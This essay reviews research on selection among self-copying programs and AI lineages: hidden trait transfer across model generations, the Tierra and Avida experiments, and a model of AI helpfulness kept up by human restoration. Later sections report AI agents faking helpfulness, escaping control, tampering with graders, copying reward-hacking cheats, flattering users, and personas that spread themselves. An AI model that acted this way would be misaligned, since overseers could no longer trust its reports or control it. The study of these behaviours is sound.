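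Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a single trait through ten generations. They trained three copies of a small language model to prefer owls, then had each copy continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then produced the numbers for the next generation. At each stage they asked the model 20 questions about choosing an animal.

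The owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer. Their first successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model, without owl training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction associated with owl training. The tenth generation still had about 58% of the first model's shift.

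When the researchers removed the model's usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal measure remained positive for every question. When they added the tenth generation's internal shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the prompt. A test of behaviour in one setting can therefore miss a trait that is still present, and an incumbent that relied on such tests could miss an unwanted goal in the same way.

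Ten generations were too few to show whether the trait would disappear. Towards the end, Vo and colleagues saw each generation keep about 93% of the previous rate. If that continued, owls would appear in about 2% of answers after another 30 generations, but if the decline stopped, the rate would stay near 21%. The setting was also narrow. The trait was harmless, every generation began again from the same original model, and the researchers chose two of the three lineages because unusually many of their answers passed the filter.

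A better test would give AI agents a goal that takes resources to pursue, and let each generation design the next. Researchers would test every generation in familiar and unfamiliar situations, examine its internal activity as well as its behaviour, and let lineages that had lost the goal compete with those that had kept it. They would also need to record what replaced the lost goals, because a population that drifted equally often towards goals involving forests, music and mathematics would threaten an incumbent much less than one that usually drifted towards growth.

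Very low failure rates would still be hard to establish. Even if all 30 training steps in the owl experiment had preserved the trait perfectly, the result would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 10% per step. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 redesign in 100,000 loses a goal, researchers would need about 300,000 redesigns with no failures. They would also have to assume that later agents, which might be far more capable than any in the test, fail no more often.

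## What experiments with self-copying programs show

Researchers have watched programs much simpler than AI systems copy themselves for thousands of generations, but nobody has followed AI systems through anything like 300,000 redesigns. The experiments show what tends to happen to the first type in an environment, how easily cheats appear, and whether improvement ever stops. They can't show whether goals last, because the programs have no long-term goals.

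### What happened to the first residents

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes putting a single hand-written program into a simulated computer called Tierra. This "ancestor" had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy to run independently. Once the 60,000-instruction memory was 80% full, a "reaper" began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray also had the computer flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. He used a simulated machine partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might have become viruses that were hard to remove.

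About 375 copies of the ancestor soon filled the memory, and then mutants began to replace them. The smallest mutant had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger. In several long runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, programs with 80-odd instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps of computation. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million steps.

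Avida, a later system, rewards programs for useful work. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each new copy took a place on a grid and killed any program already there. Programs earned extra running time by performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations over about 16,000 generations, but in none of 50 others where only EQU earned a reward.

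In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the most common program at the end was 344 mutational steps from the ancestor. The ancestor had little chance of surviving because the rewards for different operations multiplied together. A program that performed all nine operations ran about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. An incumbent with only a 1% disadvantage has a far better chance of surviving.

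The same population shows how hard it can be to spot a dangerous rival early. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation broke a simpler operation and more than halved a program's fitness. Only two programs carried this mutation alone, but one of their descendants gained EQU with the next mutation. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. An incumbent that watched only for fast-growing variants would have missed both carriers.

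In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with no self-copying programs, only 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten commands. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. A program could copy itself by overwriting its partner. The researchers set no goal for the programs, yet self-copying ones took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

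Later programs often replaced the first successful type. In one run, the first self-copying program could not tolerate zeros. Zeros spread through the soup, and a new family of programs took over. In another version of the experiment, which used the Z80 processor's instructions, the early winners copied two bytes at a time and usually lost to programs that copied whole blocks.

A program that could copy itself did not always take over. When the researchers added one working, hand-written self-copying program to a random soup, a takeover followed within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Other programs or mutations could destroy it before it multiplied. If ten such programs arrived separately, each with a 22% chance, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. Many rivals to an incumbent are therefore likely to die out by chance, but this is not a reliable defense if new ones keep appearing.

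In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) set out to produce programs that could defeat established programs. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors. In each round, an algorithm searched for a new champion that could beat the earlier ones. Some warriors copied themselves during a battle, but the algorithm did all the copying and selecting between rounds. The earlier champions never changed, so their defeats show only that a designer with many attempts can often beat an unchanging opponent.

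### Parasites and cheats

Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million steps. One kind arose when a single bit changed in the label that marked the ancestor's copying routine. The label now matched the one at the end of the program, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could use a neighbour's because Tierra let programs read and run one another's memory, though not overwrite it.

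These parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space. When hosts became rare, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance, and some 51-instruction parasites evolved a way around that resistance. Then "hyper-parasites" appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took over the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites to extinction.

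The hyper-parasites' descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, because each relied on the next to pass control back to it. Cheats of 27 instructions then appeared between these programs and took control of the processor as it was being passed. Ray did not design any of these strategies.

Parasites also helped more sizes of host survive. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and turned off mutation, and only the eight smallest survived. In a similar run with one kind of parasite added, 15 sizes survived. This resembles the effect Millidge described in plankton, where exploitation can stop any one type from taking over.

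Kumar and colleagues note that each Avida program has its own private memory, so it cannot use a neighbour's copying routine the way Ray's parasites did in Tierra. This suggests that an incumbent needs to protect its shared tools as well as its stored goals, because a rival that can use the incumbent's factories or copying software doesn't need to build its own.

### When sturdy programs beat fast ones

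A strain that reproduces slowly can beat a faster one when mutation rates are high. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) describes another Avida experiment, in which researchers let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a high one. They then took the 12 pairs of descendants with the largest differences in speed and made the two strains in each pair compete at various mutation rates. Without mutations, the faster strain reproduced at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two of them. The faster strain won every contest at low mutation rates, but at high rates the slower strain drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs.

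The slower programs won because more of their mutated offspring still worked. Wilke and Adami call this "survival of the flattest", since a mutation costs such a program little fitness, like a step sideways on flat ground. In their simplest model, a strain grows at the rate

σ × e^(−αμ)

where σ is its speed of reproduction, μ is the average number of mutations per copy, and α measures how easily mutations ruin it. A slow, sturdy strain B beats a fast, fragile strain A when

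μ > ln(σ_A / σ_B) / (α_A − α_B)

If A is 10% faster than B, but A's α is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, B wins above about 0.48 mutations per copy. If A is only 1% faster, with the same α values, B wins above about 0.05 mutations per copy, or one in every 20 copies. In simulations of RNA molecules, a single sturdy mutant could displace a faster type that was already established.

This gives an incumbent little help if all agents copy their files exactly, since μ is then almost zero. It might help more when agents redesign their successors, because redesign can fail often. A lineage whose designs tolerated changes could beat one that grew 1% faster but kept producing broken successors. But sturdiness in these experiments means only that the offspring can reproduce, so a successor could work perfectly and still have lost the incumbent's goals.

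### Whether improvement stops

Tierra alternated between long periods of stability and sudden change. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, later programs performed all nine rewarded operations, so new operations could earn them no further rewards. Some very short self-copying programs in *Computational Life* barely changed. These systems might have stopped improving because little was left to discover in their environments.

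Kumar and colleagues found steadier progress in 96 runs with different starting warriors. Later champions could beat or tie with more of 317 human-written warriors. Champions from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike, although their code stayed just as varied, and their behaviour changed more slowly from round to round. The experiment's design partly explains this slowdown, because the second opponent added makes up half of the opposition but the twentieth makes up only 5%. Rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77% when new warriors trained against a long history of champions instead of only the latest. An incumbent could similarly use records of old rivals to avoid losing to an old strategy.

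The best evidence on whether improvement stops comes from bacteria. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against other strains.

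In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested two curves that fitted the first 50,000 generations. The curves relate fitness (w), measured as growth relative to the ancestor in direct competition, to time in generations (t).

Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

Curve without a ceiling: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first curve can never exceed about 1.70, while the second keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first predicted a gain of 1.3% and the second a gain of 3.9%. More than 1,100 contests showed that all nine populations tested had improved, by an average of 5.1%. Most of the twelve populations have since reached 80,000 generations, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

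If the second curve continued to hold, w would be about 2.3 after a million generations (roughly 400 years) and 4.3 after a billion. A strain that stopped changing at generation 60,000 would be about 7% behind its evolving relatives by generation 120,000. An incumbent that locked its design could fall behind in a similar way, because rivals could keep finding small improvements long after the large ones had run out.

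However, a type can displace its ancestor without making better use of the available resources. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone under the standard conditions.

### What these programs could not do

First residents usually lost, and most lost to their own descendants rather than to outsiders.

| Experiment | First resident | Parasites or cheats | Later change |
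|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Lost to descendants | Many kinds | Long pauses and sudden shifts |
| Avida, logic operations | Lost to descendants | None reported | Continued after EQU appeared |
| Avida, mutation rates | Both strains present at the start of each contest | None reported | Not the subject of the contests |
| *Computational Life* | Often lost to later types | None reported | Continued in some versions, little in others |
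| *Digital Red Queen* | Algorithm sought to defeat it | Not the subject of the study | Slowed |
| *E. coli* | Lost to descendants | Not the subject of the 2015 study | Slowed but continued |

These defeats are weak evidence that an intelligent incumbent would also lose. None of the programs could foresee a rival, repair its copies, negotiate, or organise a defence against a threat it had noticed. Tierra's ancestor could have stopped the 45-instruction parasite at the start if it had been able to compare each copy with the original and delete any that differed.

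The researchers also controlled which types were fit. Ray decided how much processor time a program received for its length. Small parasites flourished when he favoured small programs, and programs in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions when he favoured large ones. Tierra shows that changing the rules can change which types win, which is much how Bostrom hoped a singleton could guide evolution. But Ray's control was limited, because his rules also produced parasites and cheats that he had not planned.

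The experimenters also chose the mutation rate. One error per 1,000 instructions is far more than ordinary computers make when copying. At that rate, about 92% of copies of an 80-instruction program are exact, but only 37% of copies of a 1,000-instruction program are. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew much longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, roughly as Eigen's threshold would suggest.

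But copying without errors would not remove all variation. Tierra's parasites mixed pieces of code from different programs, so to stop evolution, Ray had to turn off mutation and also require offspring to be identical to their parents. In *Computational Life*, self-copying programs arose about as often without random mutations as with them, because programs rewrote one another. An incumbent would therefore have to both prevent copying errors and control which programs could write to its code.

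Competition can favour less accurate copying. Three of the nine bacterial populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved unusually high mutation rates, and earlier work found that such populations improved faster. A lineage of digital agents that redesigns itself quickly without checking its successors has a similar advantage.

### Testing a capable incumbent

Recent experiments with language models bear more directly on whether competition removes a trait that puts its holder at a disadvantage. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. The researchers ran each version of the market ten times.

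In one version, agents gained 100 units for any answer and lost one unit for each token they wrote. Average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their reasoning lost fewer units but made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. When wrong answers were penalized and token use was not, accuracy rose to 94%. With no selection, it rose to 67%, although this change was not statistically significant. The fall in accuracy therefore came from selection, not from rewriting that tended to make prompts worse.

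This shows that competition can remove a useful trait when nobody pays for it. But the market was harsh. The first agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and would have spent its starting balance of 1,000 in about five rounds. By contrast, an incumbent that gives up 1% of its growth still gets richer. The agents in this market also had no memory or feedback, and nobody told them that they could go bankrupt, so they could not respond to their losses.

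Researchers could adapt the earlier proposal for testing inherited goals to set an incumbent against a growth-maximiser. AI agents would earn credits that pay for running time and new copies. The incumbent would start with 99% of the credits and spend part of its income on something that earned nothing, such as tending a simulated forest. A rival would start with the other 1% and spend everything on growth. If this made the rival grow 10% faster per generation, it would hold half of all credits after about 48 generations, provided the incumbent did nothing to stop it. With a 1% advantage it would need about 460, so a 25-generation experiment would reveal very little.

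Researchers could then add abilities to see which ones changed the result:

- The agents know the rules and can see each group's share of the credits.
- They can compare new copies with a protected original and repair or delete faulty ones.
- They can defend their credits and refuse to trade with rivals.
- They can make agreements that the market enforces.
- They can choose how often to redesign themselves and how carefully to check the results.

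In some runs, the rival should have the same abilities as the incumbent, since otherwise the incumbent might win only because it was better equipped. Other runs should start with no rival, to see whether one descends from the incumbent. Researchers would need to track both how many credits the incumbent's descendants held and whether they still tended the forest. They would also need many runs, since an incumbent that survived ten out of ten could still have a 26% chance of being displaced in each run. The experiment should run in a sealed environment, as Tierra did.

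Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, though two simulations contain parts of it. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents with different moral types remember events, communicate, share food, fight, rob and reproduce. The simulation could show which moral types spread, but the paper is about how morality evolves, not whether an established group can hold off a growth-maximiser. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also includes agents that can share, attack and reproduce, but the researchers turned off sharing and attacking and supplied plenty of resources when they tested reproduction. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths, so the agents had little need to compete.

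## Whether AI systems that depend on humans stay beneficial to them

An AI system that spends resources on people falls behind one that doesn't, unless people give it something in return. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao show that depending on people isn't enough to keep machines kind to them, contrary to what Butler thought. If one AI lineage spends resources making people richer and they buy more computers, every other lineage can run on those computers too. So helpfulness can spread only if people favour the lineages that helped them.

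### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao build their model around failures that hit a whole lineage at once. They define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. The instances of a lineage share the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and often the same data centres and power supply, so a single bug, shortage or shutdown can stop all of them. People then decide which ones to restore. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an instance is either helpful, which somewhat reduces its own growth, or self-directed. A lineage passes on the probability that its instances help.

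Some invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Suppose 80% of generations are normal and 20% bring a failure. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves three copies and a helpful one leaves two. After a failure, people restore one copy of each helpful instance and none of the self-directed ones. If a share f of a lineage's instances help, the lineage grows in the long run by a factor of

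(3 − f)^0.8 × f^0.2

per generation.

| Share that help | Copies per instance, normal generation | Copies per instance, after a failure | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.48 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.74 |

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its instances are helpful, even though a self-directed instance leaves more copies on average (2.4, compared with 1.8 for a helpful one). A lineage with no helpful instances disappears at the first failure. Over 100 generations that include 20 failures, a lineage with the 60% mixture grows to about 79 times the size of an entirely helpful one that started at the same size. This mixture can spread even if the instances don't care about people or foresee any failure, because lineages with other mixtures leave fewer descendants.

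People could also reward helpful instances in normal times. In the illustration, giving each helpful instance one extra copy would bring it level with self-directed instances, and full helpfulness would then be best. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, which says that an animal's help to its relatives spreads if the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds what the animal loses by helping. In their comparison, how accurately people pick out helpful instances takes the place of relatedness.

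### The two thresholds

When people only restore instances and give no other rewards, the best share is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here p is the chance of a failure and c is the fraction of its normal copies that a helpful instance gives up. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s is above one half. The AI lineage's own ability to restore its instances, as a fraction of people's ability, is h. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for restoration that goes to instances that didn't help, and the third for repairs the lineage can make without people.

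In the illustration, p is 0.2 and c is one third. The best share falls from 60% to 50% if people are right 90% of the time, to 33% if they are right 80% of the time, and to zero if they are right 70% of the time. At 70% accuracy, people restore self-directed instances 3/7 as often as helpful ones. If the ratio is higher than that, selection removes helpfulness altogether.

Self-repair has a similar effect. When people are perfectly accurate, the best share is 40% if the lineage can restore a quarter as much as people can, 20% if it can restore half as much, and zero if it can restore three quarters as much. The two weaknesses also add up, so if people are only 90% accurate, helpfulness disappears when self-repair reaches half of human capacity.

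These results assume that each instance acts independently, but identical copies of a model often behave alike. If all the instances of a lineage did the same thing in a given generation, the lineage couldn't hedge, and selection would favour either full helpfulness or none. In the illustration, selection would switch to favouring none once self-repair reached about 25% of human capacity.

AI systems also have less incentive to help humans when failures are rare. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, only 20% of instances stay helpful even with perfect human judgement, and none do if the systems can repair themselves at about a fifth of human capacity. Engineers who made AI systems more reliable would therefore also reduce the systems' incentive to help humans.

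The mechanism is plausible, but the "people" in the model are whoever restores the AI system, which today usually means the company that owns it. A company will restore a profitable system first, and profit is only a rough guide to whether a system benefits the public. As in the debate over domestication, much depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for.

### Two ways to stop needing people

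A lineage might invest in its own backups instead of helping people. If self-repair improved without the lineage giving anything up, helpfulness would fade gradually. But if the lineage has to divert resources to self-repair, Lo and Zhao find that it stops helping suddenly. In their example, a helpful instance gives up one copy in normal times and gains one after a failure. Once giving up that copy for self-repair would yield more than one copy after a failure, selection favours shifting entirely from helping to self-repair. The lineage would still put a fifth of its normal income into protection against failures, but none of it would go to people.

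Even if technology and people's level of care stay the same, growth in the AI population can have the same effect if people can restore only a fixed number of instances. Suppose a lineage can at first restore a tenth as much as people can. When the AI population is 7.5 times as large, people can offer each instance only 1/7.5 as much as before, which raises the ratio from one-tenth to the three-quarters limit. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, helpfulness then disappears permanently. Otherwise, failures repeatedly shrink the population to a size at which human help matters, and helpfulness can return.

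The dilution argument is weaker when one repair works for every instance, because a software patch can fix a million instances as easily as ten. The argument applies better to scarce resources such as replacement chips, electricity or skilled engineers' time.

### Free riders

Checking which AI systems have been helpful takes time and money, and everyone benefits if the checking makes AI more helpful. People who restore systems without checking them get the same benefit. In Lo and Zhao's model, where careful and careless people leave different numbers of descendants, the careful ones die out if they get no private benefit from their care.

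In the illustration, people's overall accuracy must exceed 70%. Careless people are 50% accurate because they restore a helpful instance no more often than a self-directed one. If careful people are always right, they must make up more than 40% of the population. If they are right only 90% of the time, they must make up more than half.

When careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, more checking makes AI more helpful and increases what each checker gains. A society that starts with enough checkers can end up with everyone checking, while one that starts with slightly fewer can end up with none.

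Treating carefulness as an inherited trait may make the process look slower than it is. A company can quickly stop paying for safety tests if its competitors don't pay for them. But publicly funded inspection is a familiar solution. Governments use taxes to fund food inspectors, so shoppers don't have to test their milk. A public body that evaluated AI systems, and whose findings determined which ones got computing power, could keep targeting accurate even if most people took no interest.

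### How much help is enough

Selection could favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off every year. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity increases human population growth, self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they get, the helpful share has to exceed

harm / (harm + benefit)

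where harm is the effect of one self-directed instance and benefit that of one helpful instance. If these are equal, people need more than 50%, and the 60% in the illustration is enough. If a self-directed instance does twice as much harm as a helpful one does good, they need more than 67%, and the same 60% is too little.

What happens next depends on whether AI can repair itself. If AI can grow without people, and faster than they do, the human population eventually falls towards zero. If AI can't restore itself at all, people restore fewer instances as their population shrinks, so further failures reduce the AI population and its harmful influence fades. In this model, total dependence therefore prevents AI from eliminating people, even when it doesn't make AI helpful enough to benefit them.

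In between, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which a larger human population could restore more after failures, making helpfulness more valuable to AI. All started from the same point and differed only in when failures happened. In 52%, helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations. One simulation that went badly had only one failure in the first human generation, compared with five in one that went well. With fewer failures, AI multiplied before people were numerous enough to influence it.

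Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, expense, accuracy and required share, with no self-repair. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9% of them and enough for human survival in 2.4%. Adding rewards in normal times, worth 20% of an instance's normal output, raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. With more favourable ranges for all four quantities as well, it reached 99.7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and aren't forecasts. They mainly show that several conditions have to hold together, and that regular rewards promote helpfulness much more than rescue after rare disasters does.

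Population growth is also a crude measure of how people are doing. Birth rates are low in many rich countries, and people could lose nearly all their influence over AI while their numbers stayed the same.

### What happens when controls end

For now, people can refuse to run unhelpful systems as well as reward helpful ones. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of copies a system can make if evaluators judge it self-directed. A weak penalty fails because self-direction is still an advantage. A very strong one can fail too, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake, while systems that fake helpfulness or copy themselves outside human control avoid the penalty. In one of their examples, helping takes 10% of a system's resources, faking takes 15% and escaping takes 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty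 removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Harris's result on deceptive programs has a similar cause, since in both models selection depends on what evaluators believe.

The upper limit on penalties depends on how often evaluators make those mistakes. If they made fewer, they could impose stronger penalties without driving out helpful systems, so better testing would do more good than harsher punishment.

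Faking is already a practical concern. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. The evaluation shows that agents can find such strategies, but it doesn't show that the strategies have helped any lineage spread.

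Once the penalties end, the share of helpful systems moves towards whatever level selection then favours, regardless of its earlier level. If people restore systems indiscriminately and helping takes 5% of a system's resources, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations, so this could happen within one person's working life.

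With better targeting, the decline can be so slow that people who judged the end of controls by its first few decades would probably call it a success. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended. It declined toward 48%, 38% and 20%, but took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels.

### Selection and imitation so far

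Nothing observed so far matches Lo and Zhao's whole model, but parts of it have appeared, such as people restoring a system they like. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, users who tested a flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o came back more often, and OpenAI released it in April 2025 even though its safety team had called it excessively sycophantic. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, but many paying users protested, and OpenAI restored it for them within days.

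This is a limited kind of selection. Users' attachment affected which model stayed in service, but a model that survives longer hasn't necessarily reproduced. For attachment to shape a lineage, developers would have to build later models from the ones people missed, or train later models to inspire the same attachment. Attachment can also favor harmful models. People fought to restore a model they were fond of, and flattery can make people fond of a model that is bad for them. A flattering system can therefore gain what Lo and Zhao describe as insurance without benefiting its users.

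Chatbot personas are a less familiar case. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" their chatbot. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a surge in April, mostly among GPT-4o users. The personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and persuaded users to post on their behalf. Users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are records that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, and about half worked. Some posts were explicitly meant to end up in future models' training data.

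Lopez thinks many of these relationships were harmless but most were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced the user's false beliefs. Spores are a small-scale version of human restoration, since a user who carries a persona to a new model after the old one changes has rescued it from a failure. But the user does this out of attachment, whether or not the persona has helped them.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the text pattern is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. He expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A persona that needs one person to keep talking to it does badly if that person breaks down, whereas a pattern that spreads through training data needs the person only until the text is online.

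Seeds could evolve by natural selection, because people copy them, change them and pass on some more than others. The evidence so far shows copying but gives much less support for selection. Many personas may resemble one another simply because GPT-4o tended to produce the same character for many users independently, rather than because of selection or imitation. Douglas proposed a test of strong selection, which would count against it if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, with no distinct strains suited to spreading by different routes. Repeating Lopez's survey now would help to settle the question.

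The clearest experiments test whether agents imitate each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

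Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

No type of agent reproduced more than another and no model's weights changed, even though the spread of cheating looks like an epidemic. The habit carried over within a single conversation. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, as 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% did if it hadn't. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents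 followed the rule.

A small change would add selection. Since correct code always failed the faulty test, an operator who copied only the agents with accepted work would have copied almost exclusively agents that cheated. A company that trained its next model on accepted work might do much the same by accident. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a shared memory or training data would cause lasting changes.

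Imitation also creates a problem that Lo and Zhao's model leaves out. People can refuse to restore a lineage that cheats, but other lineages may already have copied the behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Good behaviour can spread too. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. Only 12 cheated when an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings.

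### Humans and AI as one unit

Lo and Zhao treat humans and AI as two populations that might help or harm each other. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that the two could instead become parts of a single unit on which selection acts. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe joined and eventually could reproduce only together. Partners that depend on each other in this way gain little by harming each other, so mutual benefit would no longer depend on people remembering to reward good behaviour.

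For natural selection to act on pairs of humans and AI systems, the pairs would have to differ, reproduce as pairs, and have offspring that resemble them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way to arrange this. Society would require everyone to carry an AI device and would give each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families whose people and devices worked well together would leave more descendants, and selection would gradually make people and devices more dependent on each other.

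An experiment with bacteria shows how outside rules can make a group evolve as a unit. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both colours survived, because selection between wells overcame the green bacteria's advantage within each well.

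The result also shows that such an arrangement needs the partner to be unable to spread to other hosts. The bacteria couldn't move between wells, but software can move between families. Suppose an AI system would normally pass to a couple's two children. If it led them to have only one child but persuaded three other families to copy it, it would leave four copies instead of two, and its interests would again diverge from the couple's. AI systems could also change dozens of times within one human generation, so selection among them would have plenty of time to act before any child inherits one.

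Today's arrangements differ greatly from the one described in Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). Most people use a few models that companies update centrally, so children don't inherit a version particular to their parents. Rainey accepts that such central systems can change which people do well without forming a new unit that reproduces.

Businesses may be closer to meeting the conditions. Yudkowsky doubted that companies could evolve much because they can't copy the leaders who give them their character. Rainey points out that a company could put its routines, knowledge and decision-making into a portable AI system, copy that system to a new place and recruit new people around it. The new company would resemble its parent, and markets would favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves best. Those companies would probably select, train and keep workers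 according to how well they followed the AI system's routines.

Becoming one unit with AI would not make people equal partners. In complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, telling the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". People might survive and be well looked after, as mitochondria are, yet have little say over the combined system's goals. That would be a good outcome if the incumbent aimed only to keep people alive, but a bad one if it also aimed to protect their freedom.

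### Signs of a crossed threshold

Nobody can yet put real values on Lo and Zhao's thresholds, partly because there is no record of the kind of failure they describe, in which every instance that nobody restores is lost. Smaller events could still provide some evidence, since companies regularly withdraw models, suffer outages and decide which systems to restore. Independent reviewers could grade those systems by their effects on people, including people who aren't customers, and compare how often companies restored each kind. If companies restored 40 of 50 beneficial systems and 20 of 50 harmful ones, the ratio of the harmful rate to the beneficial rate would be 1/2, which is above the 3/7 limit in the illustration. The reviewers would need to judge effects separately from popularity, because otherwise a popular system that flatters its users would count as beneficial.

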